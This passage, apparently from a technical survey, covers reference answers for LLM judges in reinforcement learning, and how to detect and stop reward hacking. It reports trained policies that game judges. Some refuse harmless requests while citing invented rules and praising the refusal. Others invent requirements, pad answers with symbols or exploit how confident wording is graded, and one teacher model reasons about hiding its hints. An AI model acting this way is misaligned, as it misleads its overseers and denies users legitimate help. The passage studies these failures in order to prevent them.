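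The source of the test answers matters too. Aggarwal and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-32B as judges, one on responses from a model weaker than the policy and the other on responses from a stronger model. Each became more accurate on the kind of response it had trained on. But the policies trained with these judges averaged only 41.08 and 40.41, compared with 41.88 for the untrained judge and 43.41 for a judge trained on the policy's own responses. Similarly, Skywork-Reward-V2, which led a public benchmark for reward models, barely improved the policy, from 35.20 to 35.96.

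Which of the judge's errors a reference removes matters more than how much it raises average accuracy. Removing random errors speeds up training, but removing a consistent preference for plausible wrong answers can change what the policy learns. A reference can also introduce a consistent error by making the judge prefer answers that resemble it, which could easily go unnoticed if average accuracy still rises slightly.

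### Could the judge have found the answer itself?

A natural hypothesis is that a reference helps most when it contains information the judge could not have worked out. If the judge can solve the problem, its own solution could replace the reference.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides good evidence for the second half of this. Judges without a reference tended to accept plausible wrong answers. A judge told to recompute the answer while looking at the candidate still accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers, but only 1.2 per cent when it had to commit to its own answer first, with the candidate still in view. When judges solved the problem without seeing the candidate, their ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones rose from near chance to 0.96, where 1 would be perfect.

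These judges evidently could solve most of the problems, but they didn't use that ability when shown an answer they could agree with. A reference would have helped them a great deal, but so did solving the problem before judging, which required no reference. Comparison with a careless reference-free judge can therefore exaggerate the reference's value, and a fairer baseline is a reference-free judge that solves the problem first.

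That option stops working on hard problems. Zhou gives a bound under which the protection gained by having the judge solve the problem first depends on the judge's accuracy. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that a judge's own answer helped only if the judge got more than half of the questions right.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) turns a language model into a judge whose stated probabilities are reliable, using about a hundred labelled examples and no reference answers. The aim was to match training with an answer key. Training on the judge's rewards raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, by 4.65 points. On 1,758 training problems that the starting model mostly failed, the rewards still improved the policy but did less well than an answer key. This comparison is with an answer key rather than with a judge that reads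 a reference, but it suggests that the information missing without a reference matters on hard problems.

*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) took this further by training only on problems that its policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed in all 64 attempts. The judge was a copy of the same model, so it probably couldn't have solved them either. It read a worked solution, usually written by a person, and scored each rollout from 1 to 5 for how much of the solution's approach it contained. The judge was prompted to verify the rollout rather than solve the problem, and to give no credit for steps the rollout left out.

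The resulting policy was a better starting point for later training with an answer check than policies trained by imitation, by self-distillation or with the answer check alone. So a model can get useful rewards from a solution it could not have written. But the comparison doesn't include the same judge without the solution, so some of the benefit may come from partial credit itself, which a judge without a solution could also attempt to give.

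SP3F also fits the hypothesis, since the reference helped more on the harder of its two mathematics tests. Aggarwal and colleagues' result that only the policy trained with the smallest judge seemed to benefit fits too, but that gain came mostly from the unreliable competition and didn't recur with OctoThinker.

The main evidence against this comes from the 32B judge. Its accuracy rose by 16 points, so the reference clearly provided information it lacked, but the policy was still no better. One possible reason is that the reference helped the judge mostly on problems too hard for the much smaller policy. When every rollout in a group is wrong, showing a pointwise judge the right answer only removes some undeserved rewards.

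A pairwise judge that sees a worked solution could still rank a group in which every rollout is wrong, so the lack of a gain in these experiments is weaker evidence against privileged pairwise judging than it first appears. The result does suggest that a bare final answer is a poor reference for such groups.

To test the hypothesis directly, an experimenter would first record which training problems the judge can solve unaided. They would then train two policies on those problems and two on the rest, giving the judge reference answers for one policy in each pair. If the hypothesis is right, the references should make a clear difference only for the policies trained on problems the judge can't solve.

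### Does a reference save training data?

Sutawika and colleagues make a theoretical case that a privileged judge should reduce the amount of data the policy needs. It builds on *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), an earlier paper by Swamy, one of the SP3F researchers, and others. The argument has four steps:

1. On many tasks, it is simpler to recognise a good answer than to write one.
2. A simpler rule takes fewer examples to learn.
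3. Once a learner has the rule for recognising good answers, it only has to search among policies that do well by that rule, which is a much smaller set than all possible policies.
4. A reference makes good answers simpler still to recognise, so the saving should be larger.

The second step hardly applies to SP3F. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, was not trained on the project's data, so it had no rule to learn and needed no training examples. The remaining claim is that more accurate verdicts let the policy learn from fewer rollouts.

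The model of random errors supports that claim and gives a rough size for it. The judge's errors add noise to each win rate with a variance of p(1 − p)/(N − 1), while the best rollout's expected advantage is p − ½. The number of groups needed to average the noise down to a given fraction of the signal is therefore proportional to

p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

This is 2.58 for the judge without a reference, which is 76.4 per cent accurate, and 0.95 for the judge with one, which is 85.8 per cent accurate. On pairs of this kind, the judge without a reference would need about 2.7 times as many groups. The real saving would be smaller because the policy's own sampling adds noise that no judge can remove, and it would disappear if the judge's errors were systematic.

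Even if the saving is real, it means the policy improves faster, not necessarily that it ends up better. Sutawika and colleagues trained both policies for 500 steps and compared the final scores. If both had levelled off by then, even a large saving would not show in those scores. Their observation that SP3F used an eighth as much data as Alibaba's Instruct model doesn't test the argument either, because SP3F would have used the same number of examples without references.

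The argument also has a gap for open-ended tasks. A reference makes judging easier, but the policy never sees it and has to learn from the prompt alone what the judge will reward. In mathematics this doesn't matter, because the problem determines the answer. But suppose two ways of summarising an article are equally good, and the reference writer chose between them by a coin toss. The judge can easily tell which summary matches the reference, but the policy can't predict this from the prompt. The verdicts are therefore noise to the policy, and the reference would make it need more data. If the writer chose one style 80 per cent of the time, the policy would learn to always use that style, with no benefit to users.

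To find out whether a reference saves data, a practitioner would need to do several training runs with each judge, checkpoint the policy about every 50 steps, and count the steps each run takes to reach a fixed score. Reaching that score sooner could justify a reference even if the final scores were equal. SP3F makes 1,792 judge calls per step, so getting there 100 steps sooner would save about 179,000 calls and 25,600 rollouts.

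## Detecting a model that has learned to please the judge

The number of training steps needed to reach a fixed score is informative only while the score tracks quality. When a judge supplies the reward, a policy can raise its score by writing better answers or by learning to produce what the judge wrongly approves of, which is called reward hacking. The usual sign of reward hacking is that the training judge's scores keep rising while an independent measure of quality stalls or falls.

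Zhou used DPO to train Qwen3-4B on school mathematics, with the model answering without showing its reasoning and judging its own answers without a reference. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20 per cent. The judge accepted 91 per cent of wrong answers after training, up from 65 per cent before. When Zhou trained on an answer key instead of the judge's verdicts and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate, so the verdicts caused the problem rather than DPO.

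When the training reward is a win rate, it always averages one half, so it can't show the first of the two curves. That curve has to come from comparisons with a fixed baseline.

### When the stronger judge is fooled too

Liu and colleagues looked for this split on open-ended instructions, which have no answer key. As a stand-in for the truth, they used scores from 0 to 9 given by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to reproduce those scores. The smaller models then judged three policies during GRPO training, and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

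Training with the small judges that gave a score without reasoning first led to hacking at every judge size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies eventually earned the top score from their own judge, while gpt-oss-120b rated them worse and worse. With a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b's ratings peaked higher and declined later. Penalising the policy for drifting from the starting policy did not prevent the decline at any of the four penalty strengths tried.

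Other judges learned to reason before scoring by training on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions received rising scores from both their training judge and gpt-oss-120b, which would normally mean success. The gpt-oss-120b scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

In the 100 answers the researchers read, a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge consistently refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule against them, and added a note approving of its refusal. The prompt for gpt-oss-120b already warned against text written to win a high score, and stronger warnings did not help.

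gpt-oss-120b detected one kind of hacking and missed the other. The difference depended on whether the training judge had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, not on how closely the two agreed. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, higher than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at 85.9. When judges learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, the policies trained with them scored well only with those judges.

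Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the stronger judge's reasoning to be effective. Another explanation is that a judge that copies another model's reasoning also copies its blind spots, so whatever fools the small judge also fools the large one. This can't fully explain the result, because the policy also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard, which wasn't used in training.

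Pairwise training with versions of Qwen3-8B as judges produced the same pattern. The judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0 per cent of test pairs, and the policy trained with it hacked it severely. The judge with reasoning agreed on 94.8 per cent, and its policy did well with both judges. The table gives style-adjusted Arena-Hard scores.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
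|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |

An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 appeared to match o3 by producing text that imitated the end of the answer, praised itself, and added requirements to the user's request. The model's own answer met those requirements and the competing answer did not, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. Adding requirements suits pairwise judging in particular, because it makes the rival's answer look worse as well as making the policy's look better.

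The Arena-Hard instructions for hard prompts tell the judge to write its own answer first and compare both candidates with it. GPT-4.1 therefore had its own answer as a reference, and the policy still scored 86.2. Writing an answer first had protected Zhou's judges on mathematics, where a wrong final number differs from the judge's own. On open-ended requests, a judge can accept that its own answer missed a requirement.

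### Does a reference protect the judge?

A good reference should expose some of these tricks. If the reference answers the question fully, a response claiming that the rules forbid answering looks odd. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but in a related experiment they had gpt-oss-120b write specific scoring criteria for each prompt and gave these to a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason.

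The criteria raised the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 41.73 to 60.90 before fine-tuning and from 87.82 to 89.72 after it, but the policies still hacked the judge. This shows that extra information can make a judge more accurate without making it safe to train against. It does not test reference answers, because the criteria came from the instruction alone and described what to look for without showing the judge a good answer.

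More direct tests exist for judges that mark one answer at a time. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges comparing a solution with a reference sometimes accept text that contains no solution, such as a single symbol. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on model-based checkers, reports that Llama-3-70B accepted such text 80.6 per cent of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 per cent, GPT-4o 14.6 per cent and o1 6.0 per cent. These models are old, but the failure is striking because the judge only has to notice that there is no answer.

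A loophole matters in training only if the policy finds it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, with judges that saw the correct answer. They predicted which loophole the policy would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = rollouts per step × share containing the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

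With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that appears in 2 per cent of them and fools the judge 60 per cent of the time has an exposure of about 3, meaning it earns about three undeserved rewards per step. GRPO makes the pattern more common at each step. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of a main run.

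Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 patterns, so Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in the fine-tuning data. In most runs, they replaced about a quarter of the examples. In six later runs, they planted only two patterns, in 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples, and the policy exploited the predicted one first every time. In three control runs with nothing planted, the policy did not exploit any pattern.

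Planting isn't always necessary. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a run on school mathematics in which a 1.5-billion-parameter judge saw the true answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The judge's scores rose sharply while test accuracy peaked early, and the policy began filling its answers with brackets and HTML tags. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy prevented the worst of this, unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but a penalty on the size of the training gradient worked better.

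The choice of judge also matters. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that judges that write out a verdict are easy to fool with simple patterns, but discriminative judges, which only classify the answer, are much harder to fool. A training run with a discriminative judge showed no hacking. In Lyu and colleagues' work, the judge xVerify accepted planted text on at most 0.4 per cent of problems, and no policy exploited it.

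The policy for Beam, a far larger and newer model, also exploited a judge that had a verified answer. In one part of training, Reflection AI wanted the model to admit when it didn't know a fact. The judge compared each response with the correct answer and chose one of five grades, which depended partly on how confident the response sounded. The reference answer settled whether the fact was right but not how confident the response was, and the policy learned to exploit the way the judge inferred confidence from wording. The company then cut the number of grades to three, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one.

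On open-ended tasks, the judge has much more left to decide even with a reference. None of these experiments used a pairwise judge with a reference, so the following is a prediction. A response that is only a bracket should rarely beat an honest attempt when the judge compares the two. Persuasive padding, invented requirements and imitation of the reference's style are more likely to succeed.

Prompt difficulty should also matter. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where a fooled judge often gives the only reward in the group and the hack gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy ones. Win rates remove this protection for easy prompts, because every group has winners, however easy the prompt. Adding a correctness reward restores part of the protection, but not for groups in which every rollout is wrong, which are the groups the method is meant for.

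*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), by contrast, argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. Its judges check answers against lists of criteria, and it doesn't identify which errors lead to which outcomes. Both views can be right if the errors in its experiments were mostly random.

### Changes the judge never asked for

Most failures are less extreme than a policy that refuses every request. Reflection AI's first recipe for making Beam more helpful worked early on, but performance then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. A second recipe, with stronger judges and anchors, levelled off early. The third fixed the hacks the company had found, and the model improved throughout training.

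The judge favoured longer responses, so the company subtracted a penalty that grew with the length of the final answer. It also added two graders. One penalised unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions and self-praise, and the other penalised withholding content by asking for clarification or refusing without good reason. Using both makes sense, because a policy penalised only for saying too much could learn to say too little. The company weighted each grader's penalties by how often human labels showed they were justified.

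In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe side effects that better overall scores could easily have hidden. They used a pairwise judge to train an experimental model for English and eight Indian languages. The model gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, but it lost 24 to 38 points on tasks that call for a few words copied from a passage. Its answers contained the right words about as often as before, but it now put them in a full sentence, which typically added 9 to 17 tokens.

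On tasks that required English output, the share of responses in the right script also fell from 98.6 to 24.5 per cent, even though the reward included a term for script consistency. The model often copied the Indian-language source instead of answering in English.

A reference might have prevented the first problem by showing the judge that a bare phrase was enough. But the judge also has to be told that the answer's form matters. The prompt suggested earlier tells it to ignore the reference's layout and length, which would be a mistake on a task like this.

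A reward added to control one side effect can cause another. Raj and colleagues used a judge that did not see the policy's hidden reasoning, so its verdicts did not control that reasoning's length. When they rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, and the judge's scores improved. Rewarding a target length instead still shortened the reasoning by 60 per cent and lowered the score on a mathematics competition by more than 25 points. They settled on a penalty that applied only above a generous limit.

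Sutawika and colleagues had a similar problem with SP3F's language reward. An earlier version rewarded the fraction of the response that was in the target language. A full Swahili solution might score 0.8 because of its mathematical symbols, while a short answer with no working scored 1, so the policy learned to write short answers. With the 70 per cent threshold, both kinds of answer get the same point, so leaving out the working no longer raises the reward.

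### What to watch during training

Monitoring can begin before training, with a test of the judge. In this test, a pairwise judge compares honest attempts with empty answers, single symbols and bare claims of correctness, seeing each pair in both orders along with the reference. If any of these non-answers wins regularly, a few thousand samples from the starting policy will show whether it ever writes such text. The test covers only the tricks that someone thought to include. It is also a poor guide to later stages of training, since in several runs by Lyu and colleagues a second loophole replaced the first.

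Several hundred held-out prompts are enough for a useful comparison during training. The starting policy's answers to them are the fixed baseline. Every 50 steps or so, the training judge compares the current policy's answers with the baseline, with access to the reference answer as usual. A rising win rate shows that training is having an effect, but not whether the answers are better or only more pleasing to the judge.

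A held-out judge, from another model family and not used in training, should compare the same pairs. It can reveal a policy that has learned the training judge's quirks, but it will miss errors that the judges share. In Zhou's experiment, self-play also raised the share of wrong answers accepted by two outside judges, from 48 to 57 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 76 to 92 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. Even when three judges from different families had to agree, they accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers.

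Judges can also share unwarranted doubts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when judges doubt a certain kind of correct answer, the trained model learns to refuse questions it could have answered, and that a jury of judges does not remove the problem. Giving the held-out judge the reference should help with both kinds of error, but a wrong reference will mislead both judges.

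One check is to use a judge that doesn't see the reference, as in SP3F, but with a different model from the training judge. It can catch a policy that has merely learned to imitate the reference, but it will miss plausible wrong answers. On hard problems, it may also raise false alarms because it can't detect the policy's improvement.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the reference answer for auditing. A judge reads it and flags hacked responses, such as a refusal where the reference gives a normal answer. The paper also reports the share of flagged responses among those that the training reward scored above the earlier model's response to the same prompt. If that share is high, the training reward favours hacks.

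If some prompts have checkable answers, a program can mark the model's responses without either judge seeing the results. This is the most trustworthy signal, and even a project about open-ended writing can include a hundred such prompts. It can't detect hacks that appear only on open-ended prompts. A few tasks outside the training mix are also worth adding, since the Indian-language model's losses were on translation and copying short answers.

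**Counters.** A program can track the length of answers and hidden reasoning, the share of answers in the requested language, and how often the model refuses or responds with a question to the user. These counters take little enough compute to run on every rollout, but they miss any hack that looks like normal work. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the hacks were ordinary wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, and in Zhou's experiment the wrong answers that fooled the judge became shorter.

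Another useful metric is the share of comparisons in which the judge gives no verdict. When Raj and colleagues limited their judge to 4,096 tokens, its score on JudgeBench fell from 88.3 to 83.7 because it sometimes ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. If the training code treats a missing verdict as a tie, a weak rollout could gain half a point by being so long or confusing that the judge never finishes.

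**Human readers.** Somebody should read a random sample of answers at each evaluation, with the reference alongside. If a share f of the answers contains a trick, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Someone who reads fifty answers has a 92 per cent chance of seeing a trick that appears in 5 per cent of outputs, but only a 39 per cent chance of seeing one that appears in 1 per cent. The invented refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 would have been obvious to a reader from the first answer. Readers are less reliable at catching subtle errors and at judging answers in languages they don't read well.

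Human ratings can also show whether the automatic judges are still trustworthy. For Beam, five people rated each pair of answers, and Reflection AI averaged the three ratings that agreed most. At the end, the judge that tracked progress predicted that Beam would beat the model GLM-5.2 in 56.5 per cent of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3 per cent. This close match is good evidence that the final gains came from more than learning to please the judge.

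### When to stop

A stopping rule is best fixed before training, when nobody is yet attached to a rising curve. One reasonable rule is to stop when the held-out judge's win rate has been at least 5 points below its best for two evaluations in a row, then go back to the best checkpoint. Suppose the two judges give these win rates against the starting policy:

| Step | Training judge | Held-out judge |
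|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 59% | 57% |
| 200 | 67% | 62% |
| 300 | 75% | 61% |
| 400 | 84% | 56% |
| 500 | 91% | 49% |

The held-out judge's figure peaks at step 200 and is 6 points below that peak at step 400 and 13 points below it at step 500. The practitioner therefore stops training at step 500 and keeps the checkpoint from step 200. The last checkpoint would have looked best on the training judge's curve alone.

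With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a single small drop is weak evidence of a real decline. The best score so far is also partly luck, which makes later scores look worse. The threshold may need adjusting for each judge and task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets separate alarm thresholds for every combination, because judges use different parts of the same scoring scale.

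The rule won't trigger if the policy fools both judges, as it did in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. The warning sign in those experiments was that gains suddenly sped up after hundreds of slow steps. An unusually fast gain should therefore pause the run until somebody has read the new answers, even if every judge approves of them. The run should also pause if accuracy on the hidden answer key falls, or if refusals or language change sharply.

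## Other ways to use the same reference in training

A policy can learn to produce whatever a judge favors because the judge's verdicts are the reward. Training can also use reference answers in ways that don't change the reward or don't need a judge. The simplest is supervised training on the references, which produced most of the gain in Shi and colleagues' experiments. The alternatives below differ in what receives the reference and in whether using it changes the goal of training or only how quickly the policy reaches that goal.

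### A critic that reads the answer

The extra network that GRPO dropped is called a critic. It predicts the final reward from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the advantage is

advantage = final reward − critic's prediction just before that token

A privileged critic also reads the reference. The policy never sees it, and nobody needs the critic once training ends.

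Subtracting a prediction doesn't change what the policy learns on average, provided the prediction doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to choose. Suppose the policy's next word is "add" with probability 0.3 and "multiply" with probability 0.7. When it samples "add", the optimiser raises that word's score by 0.7 times the advantage. When it samples "multiply", the optimiser lowers the score of "add" by 0.3 times the advantage. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward therefore changes the average push by

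−(0.3 × 0.7 × b) + (0.7 × 0.3 × b) = 0

The baseline changes how much the push varies from sample to sample, but not its average. If "add" leads to a correct answer 90 per cent of the time and "multiply" 80 per cent, the average push towards "add" is 0.021 with or without a baseline. Subtracting the overall success rate, 0.83, cuts the variance of the push by a factor of almost eight. Estimating the right direction equally well then takes about an eighth as many samples.

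A group average already provides a baseline like this, but a critic can revise its prediction as the policy writes its answer. Suppose the policy enters a wrong number in a Sudoku and can't recover. A critic that sees the solved grid can predict a reward of 0 from then on, so the tokens after the mistake get an advantage of 0. GRPO, which uses the group average, would penalise every token in the attempt equally.

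A judge's verdicts replace the final reward, so they change the training objective, and more samples won't correct the judge's consistent errors. A wrong reference does less harm when it is given to a critic. The critic's predictions get worse and training gets noisier, but the policy is still rewarded only for correct answers.

However, a critic learns to predict a reward, so training still requires a checker or a judge to provide one. A critic also can't provide a learning signal when every rollout in a group fails, because an accurate critic will predict the reward of 0 and the advantage will be 0.

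### What privileged critics have gained

In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on tasks that a program can mark. They compared GRPO's group average, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic.

| Task | Rollouts per prompt | What the privileged critic saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym (generated puzzles) | 1 or 8 | The correct answer | Ahead of the ordinary critic, but only slightly with 8 rollouts |
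| CodeIO (predicting a program's inputs or outputs) | 4 | The other three rollouts and their rewards | Ahead of the group average, while the ordinary critic fell slightly behind it |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | The solved grid | The largest gain over the ordinary critic |

The privileged critic did best in every setting, over two or three runs each. The comparison with the ordinary critic is fair, since both used the same hardware. The comparison with GRPO is less fair, because GRPO used two to four eight-GPU machines and either critic needed two more. The CodeIO result isn't evidence about references, because the critic didn't see a reference there.

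These results are rewards on the training tasks, not scores on a separate test. The difference matters in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), which tested a critic-based method that samples only one response per prompt. In a deliberately small experiment, it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that the model could already solve. Showing the critic the reference answers made the training reward rise faster. Accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not in the training set, also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then declined.

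The experiment was prone to overfitting because it ran for 1,500 iterations of 1,024 rollouts, or about 1,050 attempts at each problem. When Qi and colleagues trained the same model on 40,300 problems, giving the critic the reference answers sped up training and improved AIME scores. Full solutions helped modestly, although only about 7,300 of the problems had them. The Sudoku experiment in *Le Critique* was much less repetitive, as the policy would have trained on each of its 5,000 puzzles only about twice.

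Qi and colleagues also trained a model on open-ended prompts, with a judge scoring each response against a list of criteria. Showing the critic the same criteria improved its predictions but not the policy. They suggest the task may have been too easy for better predictions to matter.

### How far the guarantee holds

The argument that a critic leaves the average gradient unchanged applies to the simple formula above, which both papers treat as a special case of a formula with a setting called λ. At λ = 1, the advantage compares the final reward with the critic's prediction. At lower values, it depends more on whether the critic's prediction rises after the policy chooses a token, so a privileged critic partly acts as a judge of unfinished answers. The prediction after a token depends on that token, so the critic's errors no longer cancel on average and affect what the policy learns.

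Small changes in λ have large effects, because the weight of the final reward for a token n steps from the end is about λⁿ. The small experiment in which accuracy peaked early appears to have used λ = 0.99. With 1,000 tokens left, the final reward's weight is only 0.00004, so nearly all the signal comes from the critic. The critic's errors, as well as faster overfitting, could therefore explain the early peak. Repeating the experiment with λ = 1 would help separate the two.

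Two groups got better results by setting λ below 1, which gives up some of the guarantee. Qi and colleagues' final recipe adjusts λ to the length of the response, so that the final reward has a weight of about 8 per cent for the first token. Venkatraman and colleagues kept λ at 1 in their main experiments, but when they lowered it to 0.999888 on Reasoning Gym, rewards rose clearly with both the ordinary and the privileged critic. At that setting, the final reward keeps about 40 per cent of its weight over 8,192 tokens.

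Even with λ = 1, the guarantee isn't exact in practice, because both methods limit how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit blocks the change when the policy samples "add" but not when it samples "multiply", the two halves of the earlier sum no longer cancel. Most GRPO implementations have similar limits, so this drawback isn't specific to critics.

### A teacher that reads hints

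Another approach is to give the reference to a copy of the policy, which uses it to demonstrate better behaviour. This can help when the policy fails every attempt, because the copy may succeed with the reference's help.

In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) used one model as both teacher and student, with hints in its prompt only when it was the teacher. The hints came from successful attempts by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rather than from reference answers. The hints listed the software tools DeepSeek-V3.1 had used, with or without the inputs, or summarised its approach. The tasks were planning trips (Travel Planner) and serving a shop's customers (τ-Bench retail), and the environment supplied the rewards.

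They tried two methods. In π-Distill, the teacher makes the attempts. One part of the training rewards the teacher for succeeding and penalises it for behaviour that the student would be unlikely to produce. Another part trains the student on the same attempts. Either part can run alone, since the teacher and student share all their parameters. In on-policy self-distillation, the student makes the attempts, and the training penalises it more the further its choices diverge from those the teacher would make.

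| Training of Qwen3-8B | Travel Planner | τ-Bench retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Imitating DeepSeek, including its reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| π-Distill, training only the teacher | 44.1% | 29.7% |
| π-Distill, training both | 41.1% | 30.6% |
| π-Distill, training only the student | 40.7% | 31.1% |

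All the scores are for the model working without hints. On Travel Planner, π-Distill came close to DeepSeek's 45.0 per cent, but on τ-Bench it stayed well below DeepSeek's 51.3. The comparison probably favours the methods that train with hints slightly, because Penaloza and colleagues report each one's result with the best of several kinds of hint, and reinforcement learning without hints involved no such selection.

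The hints didn't always help. Some made the untrained teacher worse, and training only the student on the teacher's attempts often gained little. Training the teacher usually taught it to use the hints. But when the hints were only the names of tools, a teacher trained alone on τ-Bench could learn to ignore them, and the result was worse than reinforcement learning without hints. Results tended to be worse when the hints changed the model's behaviour a lot, since the student had more trouble imitating it.

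A teacher may also mention its hints, which would make no sense to a user. Penaloza and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each message containing a term such as "hint", "secret" or "privileged information". This only modestly reduced the share of attempts that mentioned the hints, and the share kept rising during training. The penalty barely changed task performance. The student didn't mention hints more often when tested without them, so the teacher's mentions did little visible harm.

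A keyword search can't detect a teacher that uses a hint without mentioning it. In one Travel Planner attempt, the model's reasoning included a reminder to avoid mentioning hints. A teacher that has read a full solution could choose the right method without saying why, and the student would learn to make the same choice without the information behind it. Venkatraman and colleagues raise this problem as an argument for privileged critics, which never give the policy anything to imitate.

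### Advice as well as a verdict

A judge that reads a reference can also write critiques that explain how to improve a rollout. In the method described earlier, Huang and colleagues have the policy use these critiques to rewrite its failed answers. On open-ended prompts, they instruct the judge to write each critique as if only one answer existed, and not to copy or paraphrase the reference.

Nothing enforces these instructions, and the paper doesn't measure how often the judge breaks them. Some leakage is hard to avoid. If the reference mentions a side effect of a medicine and the rollout doesn't, useful advice will mention the missing side effect. This is harmless if the policy could have produced this fact from the prompt alone, but if it couldn't, training on a rewrite that includes the fact may encourage guessing.

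For mathematics, Huang and colleagues reveal the correct final answer in the feedback on a wrong solution and instruct the policy not to work backwards from it. The program that marks the rewrite checks only the final answer, so it would accept a solution with invented steps.

The method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on open-ended benchmarks to 50.2, compared with 39.9 when the same judge gave only verdicts. Qwen3-8B gained less, from 67.0 to 69.3. On three mathematics competitions, Qwen3-8B gained 2 to 4 points over ordinary GRPO.

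Part of Llama's 10-point gain comes from one unusual score. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 53.4 per cent, but the benchmark's adjustment for length raised this to 69.7 per cent, and the average counts the adjusted rate as a separate score. Without the adjusted score, the gain is 7 points. The method also samples twice as many answers per prompt, but this explains little of the gain, since doubling the number of answers for the verdict-only method raised its average by only 2.2 points.

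The critiques themselves seem to help. Huang and colleagues removed parts of the method and compared the results on four open-ended scores. Llama averaged 48.8 with critiques, 39.6 when it rewrote its answers without them, and 36.2 with the verdict-only method. However, the judge has about 30 times as many parameters as the policy, so it might have written good critiques without a reference. Repeating the run with the same judge but no reference would show how much the reference contributed.

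### Rewards without a judge

The least compute-intensive way to use a reference is to have a program measure how similar each rollout is to it. *BLEUBERI* (2025) does this with BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts the short runs of words a text shares with one or more references, and uses the score as the reward in GRPO. Across four benchmarks, the trained models did about as well as models trained by imitation or with a reward model. Computing BLEU was up to 48 times as fast as running an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

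This is surprising, because a shared phrase is weak evidence that an answer is right. BLEU agreed best with reward models on writing and code, and poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers can look quite different.

ROUGE, a similar measure, worked less well as a reward for Shi and colleagues, whose policies had already learned to imitate the references. *BLEUBERI*'s results suggest that rewarding shared words has much the same effect as imitation. If so, those policies would have had less to gain from ROUGE, and BLEU may also work reasonably well in place of imitation but poorly after it.

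A reward can also come from the policy's own probabilities. After the policy writes its reasoning and conclusion, the training code replaces the conclusion with the reference answer and calculates the probability the policy assigns to that answer. Reasoning that makes the correct answer more probable gets a higher reward. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.2 after the reasoning from one failed attempt and 0.001 after the reasoning from another, the first gets the higher reward, so this method can rank a group of attempts even when every final answer is wrong.

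Scoring reasoning by the probability the policy then gives the reference answer works best when answers are short. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token reference a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole text is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. Averaging over the tokens avoids this, but the average then depends heavily on common words that are likely whatever the reasoning. A correct answer in different words also gets no credit, because the calculation covers only the reference's wording.

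### Choosing between them

Giving the reference to a critic is the least risky way to use it when a program can already grade the answers and the policy sometimes succeeds. If the policy always fails, training needs a way to rank the failures or an example of a success.

| Use of the reference | What reads it | What the policy learns from | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
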